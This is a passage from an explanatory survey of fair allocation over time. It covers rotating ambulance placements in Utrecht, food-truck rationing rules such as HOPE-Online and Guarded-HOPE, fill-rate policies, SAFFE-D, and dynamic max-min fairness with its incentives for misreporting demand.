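Lodi and colleagues test their method on the ambulance service of Utrecht in the Netherlands. The area has 19 ambulances and 217 zones, 18 of which contain a base. Each zone needs between one and four ambulances within 15 minutes' drive, depending on its population density. A zone that has enough on a given day counts as covered and gets a benefit of 1. Otherwise it gets 0. Each day, at least 95 percent of zones must be covered. The plan runs for 30 days, and unfairness is the difference in covered days between the zones covered most and least often.

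Counting covered days is one way to add up benefits. Lodi, Sankaranarayanan and Wang use two streets to show why the choice matters. An ambulance can reach the first in 10 minutes every day, and the second in 1 minute on three days of the week and 15 minutes on the other four. If a day's benefit is 15 minus the number of minutes, the second street has the higher average, 6 against 5, though most people would probably rather live on the first. Their version of the method also works with other summaries, such as the worst day or the share of days above some standard.

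In the Utrecht problem, managers also don't want too many ambulances to change base from one day to the next, so the plan limits how many may move. This limit makes the order of the days matter and the problem much harder.

There are about 8.6 billion ways to distribute 19 identical ambulances among 18 bases, and a plan needs one for each day. Lodi and colleagues split the problem in two. They first ignore the limit on moves, so a plan only has to specify how many days to use each placement. A linear program chooses these numbers for a short list of placements, allowing fractions of a day. Its solution also assigns a value to covering each zone, and a second program uses these values to search for a new placement that would make the plan fairer. The algorithm, which uses a technique called column generation, adds this placement to the list and repeats both steps until it can find no more.

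The algorithm next puts the days in order. It uses a graph with a point for each placement that the linear program uses, and a line between two points if the service can switch between them without moving too many vehicles. Any route that visits 30 points, with repeats and stays allowed, is a valid plan. A separate program searches for the fairest route. The linear program ignores the limit on moves and allows fractions, so its answer is a lower bound on unfairness, and any route that matches it must be optimal. If no route matches it, the algorithm requires at least one day to use a placement outside the current set and starts again.

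When 40 percent or more of the fleet could move each day, the algorithm found a plan for Utrecht and proved it optimal. The plan covers every zone on at least 22 of the 30 days and some zones on all 30. The search took about five minutes at 40 percent and less than one minute at 60 percent or more. With 30 percent of the fleet free to move, the best plan found within the 20-minute time limit covered the worst-off zone on only 15 days. With 10 or 20 percent, the algorithm found nothing better than the largest possible gap of 30 days. Better plans may exist in these cases.

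Every fixed placement produces a gap much larger than eight days. If a single placement could cover every zone, repeating it would reduce the gap to zero, which the proof of optimality rules out. Any fixed placement therefore leaves at least one zone short of ambulances all month.

Relaxing the daily coverage requirement makes fairer plans possible, as these results with no effective limit on moves show:

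| Zones that must have cover each day | Covered days for the worst-off zone | Average share of zones covered |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22 of 30 | 95.4% |
| 90% | 23 of 30 | 92.0% |
| 85% | 25 of 30 | 90.5% |

Going from 95 to 85 percent gives the worst-off zone three more covered days a month. But it also leaves about 11 more zones without full cover on an average day, which looks like a poor trade-off for an emergency service.

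Lodi and colleagues also generated 20 artificial cities with 50 to 400 zones. The algorithm solved all of them when half the fleet could move each day, but only nine when a tenth could. Ambulance managers would prefer the tighter limit, under which the algorithm works less well.

An earlier study of Utrecht found a smaller effect from rotating placements. In *Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning*, Jagtenberg (2016) simulated calls, journeys and busy vehicles to find 11 placements with high overall coverage, then calculated how much time to spend in each to maximize Nash welfare, with zones weighted by population. The best mix used four placements, each for between 19 and 38 percent of the time. Compared with the single placement that reached the most people on time, it raised Nash welfare from 0.834 to 0.853 and lowered overall coverage from 91.0 to 90.7 percent. Jagtenberg and Mason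 (2020) later published the thesis's approach as *Improving fairness in ambulance planning by time sharing*.

The two studies measure different things. A sparsely populated zone has little influence on Jagtenberg's weighted measure, but it can determine the whole gap in the 30-day plan. Jagtenberg left out zones that no ambulance could reach in time from any base, because one uncovered zone would have made Nash welfare zero. Both studies suggest that rotation can make a service fairer, and in Jagtenberg's it reduced coverage very little.

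### What a plan cannot do when demand is unknown

All these methods assume that an allocation brings the same benefits whenever the planner uses it. If benefits change in a known way, the planner can still optimize the whole schedule, as in the earlier example where giving the third agent the entire pool in the last period made all totals equal. But the planner must then choose when to use each allocation as well as how often. Lodi, Sankaranarayanan and Wang note that their framework does not apply if, for instance, people care more about service at peak hours than at other times.

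If the changes are unknown, a fixed plan may be wrong. Suppose the agents in the 2-to-1 example follow their three-period plan, and the second agent turns out not to need the unit in the last period. The totals are then 2 and 1, and there is no time left to correct them. Replanning after every period helps only while enough periods remain, and it can't account for unforeseen changes. In the lecturer example, a planner who doesn't know about the coming absence would reasonably assign all three courses to the lecturer who is behind.

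The Utrecht plan has a similar limitation. It specifies where ambulances wait at the start of the day, but not what to do once several are out on calls. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this by solving a new optimization problem in each period to choose ambulances for new emergencies, and it can also reposition those that are free.

*Fair resource allocation over time* (Bampis, Escoffier and Mladenovic, 2018) studies a planner who wants the worst-off agent to do well in each period and also earns a reward for every item that stays with the same agent from one period to the next. Like the limit on moving ambulances, the reward discourages changes between periods. Finding the best plan is computationally hard even if the planner knows everything in advance, there are only two agents, and every item is worth either 0 or 1.

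Without foresight, the planner can guarantee at least half the best possible score, provided that any agent can receive any item and the planner can solve each single-period problem exactly. That guarantee disappears if some agents cannot receive certain items. Suppose the planner gives the first of two agents an item that is worth nothing to either. If only the second agent can hold it in the next period, the planner has to move it and scores zero. A planner who had known this would have given it to the second agent from the start and earned the reward for not moving it. Bampis and colleagues prove that seeing one period ahead guarantees at least a sixth of the best possible score, even with these restrictions.

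## Making one stock last when later demand is uncertain

Most allocators have some information about later demand but don't know it exactly. A food truck operator, for example, has records of how many people usually come to each stop. This information matters most when a single stock has to last, because every unit handed out now is unavailable later.

### One truck, three sites

Suppose a truck carries 120 units of food to three sites, each of which usually attracts about 20 people. One day, 10 people come to the first site, 20 to the second and 30 to the third, and the operator sees each crowd only on arrival. Everyone could use at least 5 units. The hindsight share is 120/60, or 2 units per person. The table shows what each person gets under several rules.

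| Rule | Site 1 (10 people) | Site 2 (20 people) | Site 3 (30 people) | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budget for each site | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Replan at each site, expecting 20 people at every later one | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| The same cautious amount for everyone | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 24 |
| Hindsight | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first rule sets aside 40 units per site regardless of crowd size, so people at the 30-person site get a third as much as people at the 10-person site. Under the second rule, the operator counts 10 people at the first site, expects 40 more, and divides 120 units by 50, giving each person 2.4. At the second site, 96 units are left for the 20 people there and an expected 20 at the last site, which is again 2.4 each. But 30 people come to the last site, and the remaining 48 units give them only 1.6 each. Under the cautious rule, the operator plans for 75 people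 in all and gives everyone 1.6 units. Nobody envies anybody, but 24 units are left over, enough to have given everyone another 0.4.

HOPE-Online, a rule from Sinclair, Jain and colleagues (2020) in *Sequential Fair Allocation of Limited Resources under Stochastic Demands*, replans in this way. At each stop, it replaces unknown later demands with their forecast distribution, computes the allocation of the remaining stock that would maximize Nash welfare, and gives the current agent their part. It repeats this at the next stop with whatever is left.

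A variant, HOPE-Full, divides the original stock among all agents, including those already served. This is closer to the hindsight calculation, but it doesn't adjust for earlier mistakes. At the truck's third site, it would calculate the correct share of 2, which needs 60 units when only 48 remain. In simulations with 100 agents whose demands averaged 15 units, the largest deviation from any agent's hindsight allocation averaged 2.16 units under HOPE-Online and 4.68 under HOPE-Full. For a rule that met every demand in full until the stock ran out, the average was 6.68.

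Replanning leaves the last site with whatever forecast error remains. In the example, the first two decisions would have been the same however many people were waiting at the third site. With 48 units left, each person there gets 1.6 units if 30 are waiting, 2.4 if 20 are, and 4.8 if 10 are.

### Why less envy means more waste

In their later paper on the food truck, Sinclair and colleagues measure a rule in three ways. With one resource, envy is the largest difference between any two people's allocations. Waste is the amount left at the end. The third measure is the largest distance between anyone's allocation and the hindsight share. The cautious rule has no envy, a waste of 24 and a distance of 0.4. In general, the distance can exceed the envy by at most the waste per person, which here is 24/60 = 0.4.

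Now let the route have T sites, with a stock that grows in proportion to the expected number of people. The main result is that envy and waste are inversely related. If a rule reliably keeps envy below some small limit L, there is a probability of roughly one in twelve or more, however long the route, that it will waste an amount of at least the order of

min( √T, 1/L ).

Halving the envy therefore doubles the unavoidable waste, until the waste reaches about √T.

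The square root arises because random errors partly cancel. Some crowds are larger than expected and others smaller, so the total over T sites differs from its forecast by about √T people. Since the total is proportional to T, the hindsight share is uncertain by about 1/√T. The operator has to choose an amount for the first site before any of this uncertainty resolves, so no rule can reliably stay closer than about 1/√T to the hindsight share.

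Waste comes from the reserve held for the last sites. To protect the people at the last k sites, an operator must hold back enough for about √k more people than expected. If only the expected number come, about √k units are left over. The operator can use up this surplus by giving people extra, but the envy limit caps the extra at L per person, so k sites can absorb only about kL units. That is enough when k is greater than 1/L². Once fewer than 1/L² sites remain, the operator can no longer use up the surplus, which by then is about √(1/L²), or 1/L, units.

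On a route of T = 1,000 sites, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, an envy limit of 1/√T, or about 0.03, leads to waste of √T, or about 32 units. Relaxing the limit to T^(−1/3), or 0.1, reduces the waste to T^(1/3), or 10 units. The relaxation helps only if the operator adjusts the amounts along the way, because giving everyone a flat amount that is 0.1 too low wastes T^(2/3), or 100 units.

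### Guarded-HOPE

Sinclair and colleagues also give a rule, Guarded-HOPE, that achieves this trade-off up to constant and logarithmic factors. It uses only two amounts.

The lower guardrail is an amount that the stock can cover even if a large crowd comes. For the truck, planning for 75 people makes it 1.6. The upper guardrail is the lower one plus the envy that the operator is willing to accept, say 0.6, which makes it 2.2. At each site, the operator counts the people present and checks whether the remaining stock would cover

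(upper amount × people here) + (lower amount × the most people likely to come later).

If it would, everyone at the site gets the upper amount. Otherwise everyone gets the lower amount.

Suppose the operator is confident that at most 52 people in total will come to the last two sites, and at most 30 to the last one. At the first site, giving everyone the upper amount of 2.2 takes 22 units, and reserving 1.6 for each of 52 later people takes another 83.2. The total is 105.2 and the truck has 120, so everyone gets 2.2. At the second site, 98 units remain, and the upper amount and the reserve together take 44 + 48 = 92, so everyone gets 2.2 there too. At the third site, 54 units remain but the upper amount would take 66, so everyone gets 1.6 and 6 units are left.

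Other upper guardrails give these results on the same day:

| Upper guardrail | What people get at the three sites | Envy | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 0 | 24 |
| 1.8 | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 0 | 12 |
| 2.0 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 2.2, 2.2, 1.6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 2.4 | 2.4, 2.4, 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

An upper guardrail of 2.0 works perfectly here only because it happens to equal the hindsight share. If 10 people had come to the third site instead of 30, the same guardrail would have left 40 units on the truck. A lucky guess can avoid both envy and waste on a single day, but the theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee across many possible days.

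The guarantee also depends on later crowds staying within the limits the operator assumed. If more people come, the stock may not cover even the lower amount. The rule then divides whatever is left among the people at the current site, and later sites get nothing.

The same method works for several resources at once. Before setting out, the operator computes the Nash-welfare allocation twice, once for a large crowd and once for a small one, and then runs the test separately for each resource. HOPE-Online, by contrast, has to solve a new optimization problem at every stop. In one simulation by Sinclair and colleagues, a truck delivered cereal, pasta, prepared meals, rice and meat to a population of 25 percent vegetarians, 30 percent omnivores and 45 percent people who could use only prepared food. They based each food's value on prices in the internal market through which American food banks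 get supplies.

Attendance figures came from the New York food bank's 70 distribution sites. Attendance averaged 26 people at an apartment complex for older residents, with a standard deviation of about 3, and 315 in the town of Avoca, with a standard deviation of 57. Guarded-HOPE wasted less than a flat cautious allocation. With the looser envy limit, it wasted even less but deviated more from the hindsight share. Replanning rules wasted the least, but they offer no way to limit envy.

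These simulations drew the size of each crowd from a normal distribution with that site's mean and variance for 2019, because the food bank's data did not include individual visits. They therefore show how the rule behaves when its statistical assumptions hold, but not how often a real crowd would exceed the limits.

### Fair shares for organizations

Many suppliers serve organizations with very different needs, so they compare fill rates, the fraction of each organization's demand that they meet. Lien, Iravani and Smilowitz used fill rates for food deliveries in Chicago, and Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz used them for rationing medical supplies among hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Evaluating Fairness of Sequential Resource Allocation Policies* (Hojny, Spieksma and Wessel, 2025) compares the rules from both papers with several others.

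Lien and co-authors try to maximize the expected lowest fill rate. An exact solution has to track the remaining stock, the current demand and the lowest fill rate so far, which soon becomes too much to compute. Their shortcut looks only one client ahead. It first sets aside part of the stock for the current client and the next, in proportion to their expected share of the remaining demand. It then splits this part between the two, using the current client's actual demand and a typical value for the next client's.

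For the truck, this means setting aside 80 of the 120 units for the first two sites and dividing them among 10 people present and 20 expected, or 2.67 per person. The next two sites get 2.33 and 1.56. The shortcut also never gives a client, except the last, a higher fill rate than the lowest so far, since that couldn't raise the minimum. One large early demand can therefore limit the fill rates of later clients. This is probably why the rule left about 2 units per agent unused in the 100-agent simulation by Sinclair and colleagues, compared with 0.14 under HOPE-Online.

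The rule of Manshadi and co-authors gives a client with demand d the amount

s × d / (d + expected later demand),

where s is the remaining stock, up to a maximum of d. If everyone on the truck's route wants the same amount, this is the replanning rule again, with 2.4, 2.4 and 1.6 units per person. Hojny and colleagues report that it matches the theoretical limit on what any rule can guarantee in the worst case.

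They add their own rule, which fixes every client's allocation before the first visit. A linear program finds the amounts that maximize the average value of the lowest fill rate, and clients with identical forecasts receive identical amounts. The truck's three sites have identical forecasts, so each would get 40 units, as under the equal-budget rule. This works out to 4, 2 and 1.33 units per person.

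Whether this is fair depends on how one averages. The expected lowest fill rate is the worst-off client's fill rate each day, averaged over many days. The lowest expected fill rate is calculated by averaging each client's fill rate over many days first and then taking the lowest of those averages. The second measure can hide large variation from day to day. Sinclair and colleagues point out that receiving 1 unit for certain and receiving 10 units one time in ten are the same in expectation. The next table gives the results for 21 clients when the stock was 50 or 75 percent of expected demand.

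| Rule | Expected lowest fill rate | Lowest expected fill rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution for the first measure | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Lien and co-authors' shortcut | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Manshadi and co-authors' rule | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Amounts fixed in advance | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The fixed amounts rank first on one measure because they treat clients alike regardless of their place on the route, but last on the other because they can't respond to an unexpectedly large demand. A client that can store supplies might accept that, because good weeks make up for bad ones. The first column is more relevant for a hospital that needs ventilators today.

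Hojny and colleagues ran 250 simulations for each of 1,800 combinations of demand and supply. Earlier tests had used at most six clients, and the larger ones revealed a weakness in Lien and co-authors' shortcut. Its expected lowest fill rate under scarcity fell from 0.44 with 14 clients to 0.40 with 21. The rule of Manshadi and co-authors stayed close to the exact solution, which took about two hours to compute on 24 processor threads and used more than 100 gigabytes of memory.

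A client's place in the sequence mattered under every rule that adapts to demand. The exact solution holds back so much stock early that the last client often does very well. When supply was scarce, all the rules except the one-client-ahead shortcut achieved their highest expected minimum by serving first the clients whose demand varied most relative to its average. This makes sense because the operator then learns the most uncertain demands while there is still stock left to adjust.

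### Units that cannot be split

Ventilators and food boxes come in whole units. *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* (Averbakh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a stock of K units and several groups whose requests arrive one at a time. A request may be for several units, and the allocator may fill only part of it. Because two claimants can't share the last unit, the paper requires fairness only in expectation. Each group's expected allocation must be at least a fraction α of its expected demand. If the same situation repeats every day, a group's long-run share approaches its expected share.

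Let R be total expected demand divided by the stock K. If the pattern of arrivals can change over time, the highest α that any rule can guarantee is 1/(1 + R). When expected demand equals the stock, this is 1/2.

The allocator has to hold back some of the stock because a request might still come at the end. Suppose every request is for the whole stock of K units. Nearly all the expected demand of RK units comes early, but there is a tiny chance of a final request from another group. To meet a fraction α of the early groups' demand, the allocator must hand out αRK units on average, leaving K(1 − αR). For the late group to get the same fraction, at least αK units must remain on average. So α ≤ 1 − αR, which means α can be at most 1/(1 + R). The late request will probably not come, so on most days the reserve goes unused.

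If arrivals follow the same pattern throughout, no group can be concentrated at the end, and the guarantee improves to at least (1 − e^(−R))/R. That is 63 percent instead of 50 percent when R is 1, and 43 percent instead of 33 percent when R is 2. Rules that must either meet a request in full or refuse it can't match either guarantee.

Averbakh and colleagues use a lottery to reach 1/(1 + R). Before the first request, the allocator calculates γ, the fraction of a request that the stock is expected to cover, for each request size and arrival date. When a request arrives, the allocator serves it as far as the stock permits with probability 1/((1 + R)γ) and otherwise refuses it. At the start the stock is full and γ is 1, so with R = 1 the allocator refuses a request with probability 1/2. As γ falls, the probability of service rises, so every request receives an average of 1/(1 + R) of its size,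 whenever it arrives.

The calculation works because the allocator following this rule hands out at most R/(1 + R) of the stock on average. At least 1/(1 + R) therefore remains in expectation, which keeps the lottery's probabilities from exceeding 1. Early and late groups do equally well, but the allocator has to refuse people while plenty of stock is left, which would be hard to explain to them.

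The paper also criticizes the lowest expected fill rate as a measure for groups that sometimes have no demand. By convention, a group that wants nothing has a fill rate of 1. Suppose a group wants 100 units on one day in a hundred and nothing otherwise. A rule that never serves it still gives it an average fill rate of 0.99. Dividing expected allocation by expected demand instead gives the correct answer, zero.

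### Agents who return

Each person in the truck example appears only once. If the same agents come back, the allocator has to consider what they have already received and what they may want later. Hassanzadeh and colleagues designed a rule called SAFFE for this case (the name stands for Sequential Allocations with Fairness based on Future Estimates). It repeats three steps in every period:

1. Add each agent's expected later demand to its demand today.
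2. Divide the whole remaining stock by water-filling, counting what each agent has already received, so that totals rise to a common level wherever demand allows.
3. Release only today's part of each agent's share. If today's demand is a quarter of the sum from step 1, the agent gets a quarter of its share now.

Suppose 12 units remain and two periods are left. Agent 1 has already received 4 units, wants 6 today and will probably want 2 more later. Agent 2 has received nothing, wants 2 today and will probably want 8 more later. In step 1, today's demand plus expected later demand is 8 for agent 1 and 10 for agent 2. In step 2, bringing both agents to a common level of 8 uses up the stock, with 4 units for agent 1 and 8 for agent 2. In step 3, agent 1 gets 4 × 6/8 = 3 units today and agent 2 gets 8 × 2/10 = 1.6. The other 7.4 units stay in reserve. If the forecast is right, both agents finish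 with 8 units.

If the second agent never comes back, most of the reserve has no use. In the last period, the first agent takes the 2 units it wants and leaves 5.4 unused, even though it wanted 3 more units in the period before. SAFFE tends to hold back too much in this way because it treats forecasts as certain. It therefore overvalues the reserve, since its calculation leaves out the chance that nobody will claim it.

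SAFFE-D corrects for this by discounting uncertain demand. Before adding up the forecasts, it subtracts a multiple λ of each one's standard deviation, stopping at zero. If this reduces the second agent's later demand from 8 to 4, the two sums become 8 and 6, and each agent's share of the stock is 6 units. The first agent then gets 4.5 today and the second gets its full 2. The final totals depend on what happens next:

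| | Agent 2 returns and wants 8 | Agent 2 does not return |
|---|---|---|
| SAFFE | 8 and 8, none left | 9 and 1.6, 5.4 left |
| SAFFE-D | 8.5 and 7.5, none left | 10.5 and 2, 3.5 left |

The discount costs a little fairness when the forecast is right and saves nearly 2 units when the agent stays away.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between SAFFE-D's total allocations and the hindsight totals. The bound grows as T^(3/2), while the total demand of an agent that asks regularly grows only as T, so the bound is of little use over a long horizon. The evidence for the rule therefore comes mainly from simulations.

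Most of these experiments use 50 agents over 40 periods. Each agent makes two requests on average, and the stock covers half of expected demand. Plain SAFFE used 95.8 percent of the stock that agents could have used. A constant discount raised this to 97.9 percent, and a discount that shrank toward the end of the horizon raised it to 99.5 percent. The shrinking discount also cut the average deviation from an agent's hindsight total from 11 to 5 percent. For the agent with the largest deviation, it fell from 69 to 45 percent, which is still large.

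More frequent requests make the problem easier, because the allocator has more chances to correct a mistake. SAFFE-D essentially matched the hindsight allocation once agents made more than about five requests each. A smaller test, with 10 agents and 10 periods, compared SAFFE-D with a neural network that had trained on 100,000 simulated horizons without any forecasts. The network achieved slightly higher Nash welfare when agents made two requests on average, and slightly lower when they made four.

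The test on real data used five years of sales from 10 stores. Each store's daily request to a warehouse equaled its sales that day, and the warehouse's stock for the week covered half of expected demand. Three years of records were used to make the forecasts and the other two to test the allocations. SAFFE-D matched the hindsight allocation exactly. This was an easy case because every store requested stock every day and the forecasts could use the day of the week.

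Hassanzadeh and colleagues then deleted half of the requests at random:

| Rule | Stock used | Average deviation from hindsight | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFFE-D | 100% | 6% | 17% |
| SAFFE | 99.2% | 17% | 37% |
| HOPE-Online | 99.1% | 27% | 60% |
| Guarded-HOPE (looser envy limit) | 96.5% | 28% | 63% |

The comparison puts the last two rules at a disadvantage because they ignore what agents have already received and were designed for agents who ask only once. Random deletions are also easier to handle than real absences, which often coincide, as when a holiday closes every store in a region. The paper calls for tests on data in which requests are correlated over time.

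### Who bears the forecast error

A forecast that is too low hurts whoever comes last. The truck's operator expected a total of 40 people at the two later sites and 50 came, so the people at the third site got 1.6 units each instead of 2. If the operator had expected 30 people at each unseen site, the amounts would have been 1.71, 2.06 and 2.06. A forecast that is too high leaves less for the people at the front of the route, and part of the reserve goes to waste if nobody comes to claim it.

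Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern when they scaled every forecast up or down by as much as 50 percent. When forecasts were too high, most rules held back too much at first and finished with unused stock. When forecasts were too low, they used the stock early and left less for late arrivals, and Guarded-HOPE was affected most. SAFFE-D hardly changed in either case.

Part of that robustness comes from tuning λ, the strength of the discount, to offset error in the forecast. The discount needs to be larger when the forecast is too high, and smaller or absent when it is too low. An allocator who doesn't know which way the forecast is wrong can't make this adjustment in advance, but could learn it by repeating the same horizon many times.

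Even with unbiased forecasts, an allocation rule can favor agents who ask early or those who ask late. In another simulation, a third of the agents tended to ask early, a third tended to ask late, and the rest had no pattern. Each group had the same expected number of requests. Compared with the allocation chosen in hindsight, SAFFE and Guarded-HOPE favored the late askers, who benefit when a rule reserves too much. SAFFE-D treated the three groups more evenly on average. But for the agent in each group whose allocation deviated most from hindsight, plain SAFFE came closest to hindsight and was the most even across groups. In a further simulation, all three groups were equally likely to ask in any period and had the same expected total demand, but one group's larger requests came early and another's came late. SAFFE-D's worst errors fell on the agents whose larger requests came early.

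Errors that affect every site at once are the hardest to handle. The √T in the envy-waste result relies on high and low crowds canceling out, and they don't cancel if a factory closure brings 30 people to every site instead of 20. An operator who keeps expecting 20 would hand out 1.71, 1.37 and 0.91 units per person, when the hindsight share is 1.33. Sinclair and colleagues allow the forecast to change as crowds arrive, and their guarantee still holds if the updated forecasts are accurate enough. An operator who raised the later forecasts to 30 after seeing the first crowd would give everyone 1.33. But the operator can't tell from a single count of 30 whether demand is up across the region or only at that site, and has to decide how much to hand out before finding out.

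## Giving priority to those who have received least

An allocator with no forecast still knows what each agent has received. The dynamic max-min rule keeps a running total for every agent and uses each period's capacity to raise the lowest totals, as far as current demand allows.

### Filling up the lowest totals

Let A(i) be the amount that agent i has received before period t. When endowments are equal, agent i gets

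a(i,t) = min( d(i,t), max(0, L − A(i)) ).

The allocator sets the level L so that these amounts use up the pool, unless the pool can meet every demand. This is water-filling again, except that the floor of each tank is at the agent's past total, so the agents with the lowest totals receive resources first. If endowments differ, the rule compares each agent's total divided by their endowment.

In the three-agent example, the first two agents have 3 units each after two periods and the third has none. In the last period, the third agent receives all 3 units in the pool, so all three agents finish with 3 units, whereas the static rule gave them 4, 4 and 1.

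The rule is efficient because it never leaves a unit idle when somebody wants it. Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos show that it is also envy-free. Suppose t is the last period in which agent j received something while agent i got less than it wanted. At the end of t, i's total was at least as high as j's, since otherwise the rule would have given i more. In every later period in which j received anything, i got all it wanted. So i could not have done better with j's allocations.

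### Repayment depends on timing

The order of the periods affects the totals under the dynamic rule but not under the static rule. Suppose the first two agents still want 2 units in every period, and the third agent's single request for 6 units can come in any of the three periods.

| Period of the third agent's request | Static rule | Dynamic rule | Hindsight allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 1 | 4, 4, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
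| 2 | 4, 4, 1 | 3.5, 3.5, 2 | 3, 3, 3 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

If the request comes first, all totals are zero and the two rules give the same result. A request in period 2 gets some priority, but only to account for the one period in which the others have already benefited.

An agent's request can also come too late for it to catch up fully. If there is a fourth period and the third agent wants nothing until then, the other two collect 1.5 units in each of the first three periods, or 4.5 each. In period 4 the third agent gets the whole pool, which is only 3 units, so the totals are 4.5, 4.5 and 3. Exact equality would have required limiting the first two agents to 3 units each and leaving 3 units unused, which would not have given the third agent any more.

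Further requests would close the gap. If the third agent also wanted 2 units in a fifth period, it would get both, the others would get half a unit each, and everyone would finish with 5 units. But catching up after a long absence could take many periods. After 100 periods without the third agent, the others would have 150 units each, and the third agent would need the whole pool for 50 periods to catch up. The others would get nothing during that time, however urgent their needs.

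### Gaining by asking for less

Because past use lowers an agent's priority, it may do better by turning down units now to get more later. Freeman and colleagues give an example with three agents who share 3 units per period. The first agent wants 3 units in every period, the second wants 3 in periods 1 and 3, and the third wants 3 in period 2. The table shows what the first agent receives if it reports honestly and if it claims to want nothing in period 1.

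| First agent's report | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 3.375 |
| Claims to want 0 in period 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.75 |

By lying, the first agent loses 1.5 units in period 1. In period 2 its total is zero, like the third agent's, so it gets half the pool instead of a quarter. In period 3 it has priority over the second agent, who took the whole pool in period 1, and it recovers more than a unit. Its total rises by 11 percent. The second agent's total also rises, from 3.375 to 3.75. Both gains come at the expense of the third agent, whose total falls from 2.25 to 1.5.

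Whether such a lie helps depends on what others will want. If the second agent doesn't come back in period 3, the first agent gets that period's whole pool whether or not it lied, and its total is 5.25 if it was honest and 4.5 if it lied. An agent that can't predict others' demands therefore has some reason to be honest, though the rule doesn't guarantee that honesty is best.

Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos show that with one resource, no false report can raise an agent's total above 3/2 of what it would get by reporting honestly. They also construct demands for which lying raises the total by a factor of √2, so the largest possible gain is between 41 and 50 percent. An agent never gains by exaggerating its demand, because the extra units are useless to it but count toward its total and reduce its priority later.

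The bound is looser when agents need several resources at once, such as processors and memory. The rule then compares agents by their use of whichever resource matters most to each. The maximum factor is 1 + ρ, where ρ measures how much the relative importance of a resource differs between agents. No smaller factor works in general, even with two resources.

Zahedi and Freeman point out that an agent that cares only about the current period has no reason to lie. Asking for less can't increase what it gets in that period. The problem comes from agents that plan ahead, such as the many users of computing clusters who know that a deadline is approaching.

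### Ending below one's own endowment

The dynamic rule can also leave an agent worse off than if it had never joined the pool. In another example from Freeman and colleagues, three agents own 3 units each, so the pool holds 9. In each of the first nine periods, they want 1, 2 and 6 units, and all get what they want, which brings their totals to 9, 18 and 54. In the tenth period they want 9, 9 and 6. The rule gives all 9 units to the first agent, whose total rises to 18. The second agent gets nothing and stays at 18. Outside the pool, it could have used 2 of its own units in each of the first nine periods and all 3 in the tenth, for a total of 21.

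The second agent gets nothing in the tenth period and finishes with 18 units. On its own, it would have had 21, with 2 units in each of the first nine periods and 3 in the last. It never used more than it owned, and it left one unit for the others in each of the first nine periods. The rule still puts the second agent behind the first, because it counts an agent's use of its own endowment the same as its use of borrowed capacity. Equalizing totals favors agents who wanted little, whether or not the others took anything from them.

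The loss also occurs outside contrived cases. In Zahedi and Freeman's trace simulation, about 36 percent of agents ended with less than they would have had alone. This is a serious weakness when agents own the capacity, because most pools depend on their members' willingness to stay. It matters less when a public body owns the resource and the agents have no other use for it.

### What an agent can secure for itself

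So far, every useful unit has been worth the same. But a laboratory that shares a microscope may need it badly one day and hardly at all the next, and the other laboratories can't verify which. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness* (Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos, 2023) studies this case. One item is available per period, and each agent says only whether it wants the item. Of the agents that want it, the rule chooses the one with the fewest past wins relative to its fair share α, a predetermined fraction of the periods.

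They compare an agent with its own ideal utility, which is what it would get on average if it had no competitors but could take the item in only a fraction α of periods, and chose the most valuable ones. Suppose ten laboratories have equal shares and the value of a day to each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each laboratory would ideally get its best tenth of days, which are worth 0.95 each on average, so its ideal utility is 0.095 per day.

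The guarantee rests on a limit to how often others can block an agent. Call a period blocked if somebody else would win the item even if the agent asked for it. Apart from a small constant, the rule ensures that

blocked periods / (1 − α) ≤ periods won / α.

If others had blocked the agent more often than this, its low number of wins would have given it priority. Now suppose its values are independent from one period to the next, and it asks for the item in the best fraction β of periods. If a fraction b of periods is blocked, it wins about β(1 − b) of them, because nobody can tell in advance when it will ask. Putting this into the inequality gives

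1 − b ≥ α / (α + β − αβ).

An agent that asks in exactly its share of periods (β = α) therefore gets at least 1/(2 − α) of its ideal utility, which is slightly more than half. This bound holds whatever the other agents do and however the agent's own values are distributed.

Many agents can guarantee themselves more utility by asking more often. If a laboratory in the example asks on its best 10 percent of days, it is sure to win about 5 percent of all days, which gives it 53 percent of its ideal utility. If it asks on its best 45 percent of days, it is sure to win about 9 percent. Those days are worth less on average, 0.78 instead of 0.95, but the guarantee rises to 73 percent of the ideal. With 100 laboratories, a similar calculation gives a guarantee of 88 percent. The guarantee approaches 100 percent as shares become smaller, if values are spread out fairly evenly.

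The hardest case is an agent that either needs the item or has no use for it, and needs it in a fraction α of periods. It can't gain by asking more often, so its guarantee stays near one half. An agent with a 10 percent share can secure 92 percent of its ideal if it needs the item on only 1 percent of days, and 91 percent if it needs it on half of all days.

No other rule could do much better in the hardest case. Suppose each of n agents independently needs the item with probability 1/n. Their ideal utilities add up to one useful allocation per period, but the probability that nobody needs the item is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 37 percent, as n grows. Only about 63 percent of periods can then produce a useful allocation, so no rule can guarantee every agent more than about 63 percent of its ideal.

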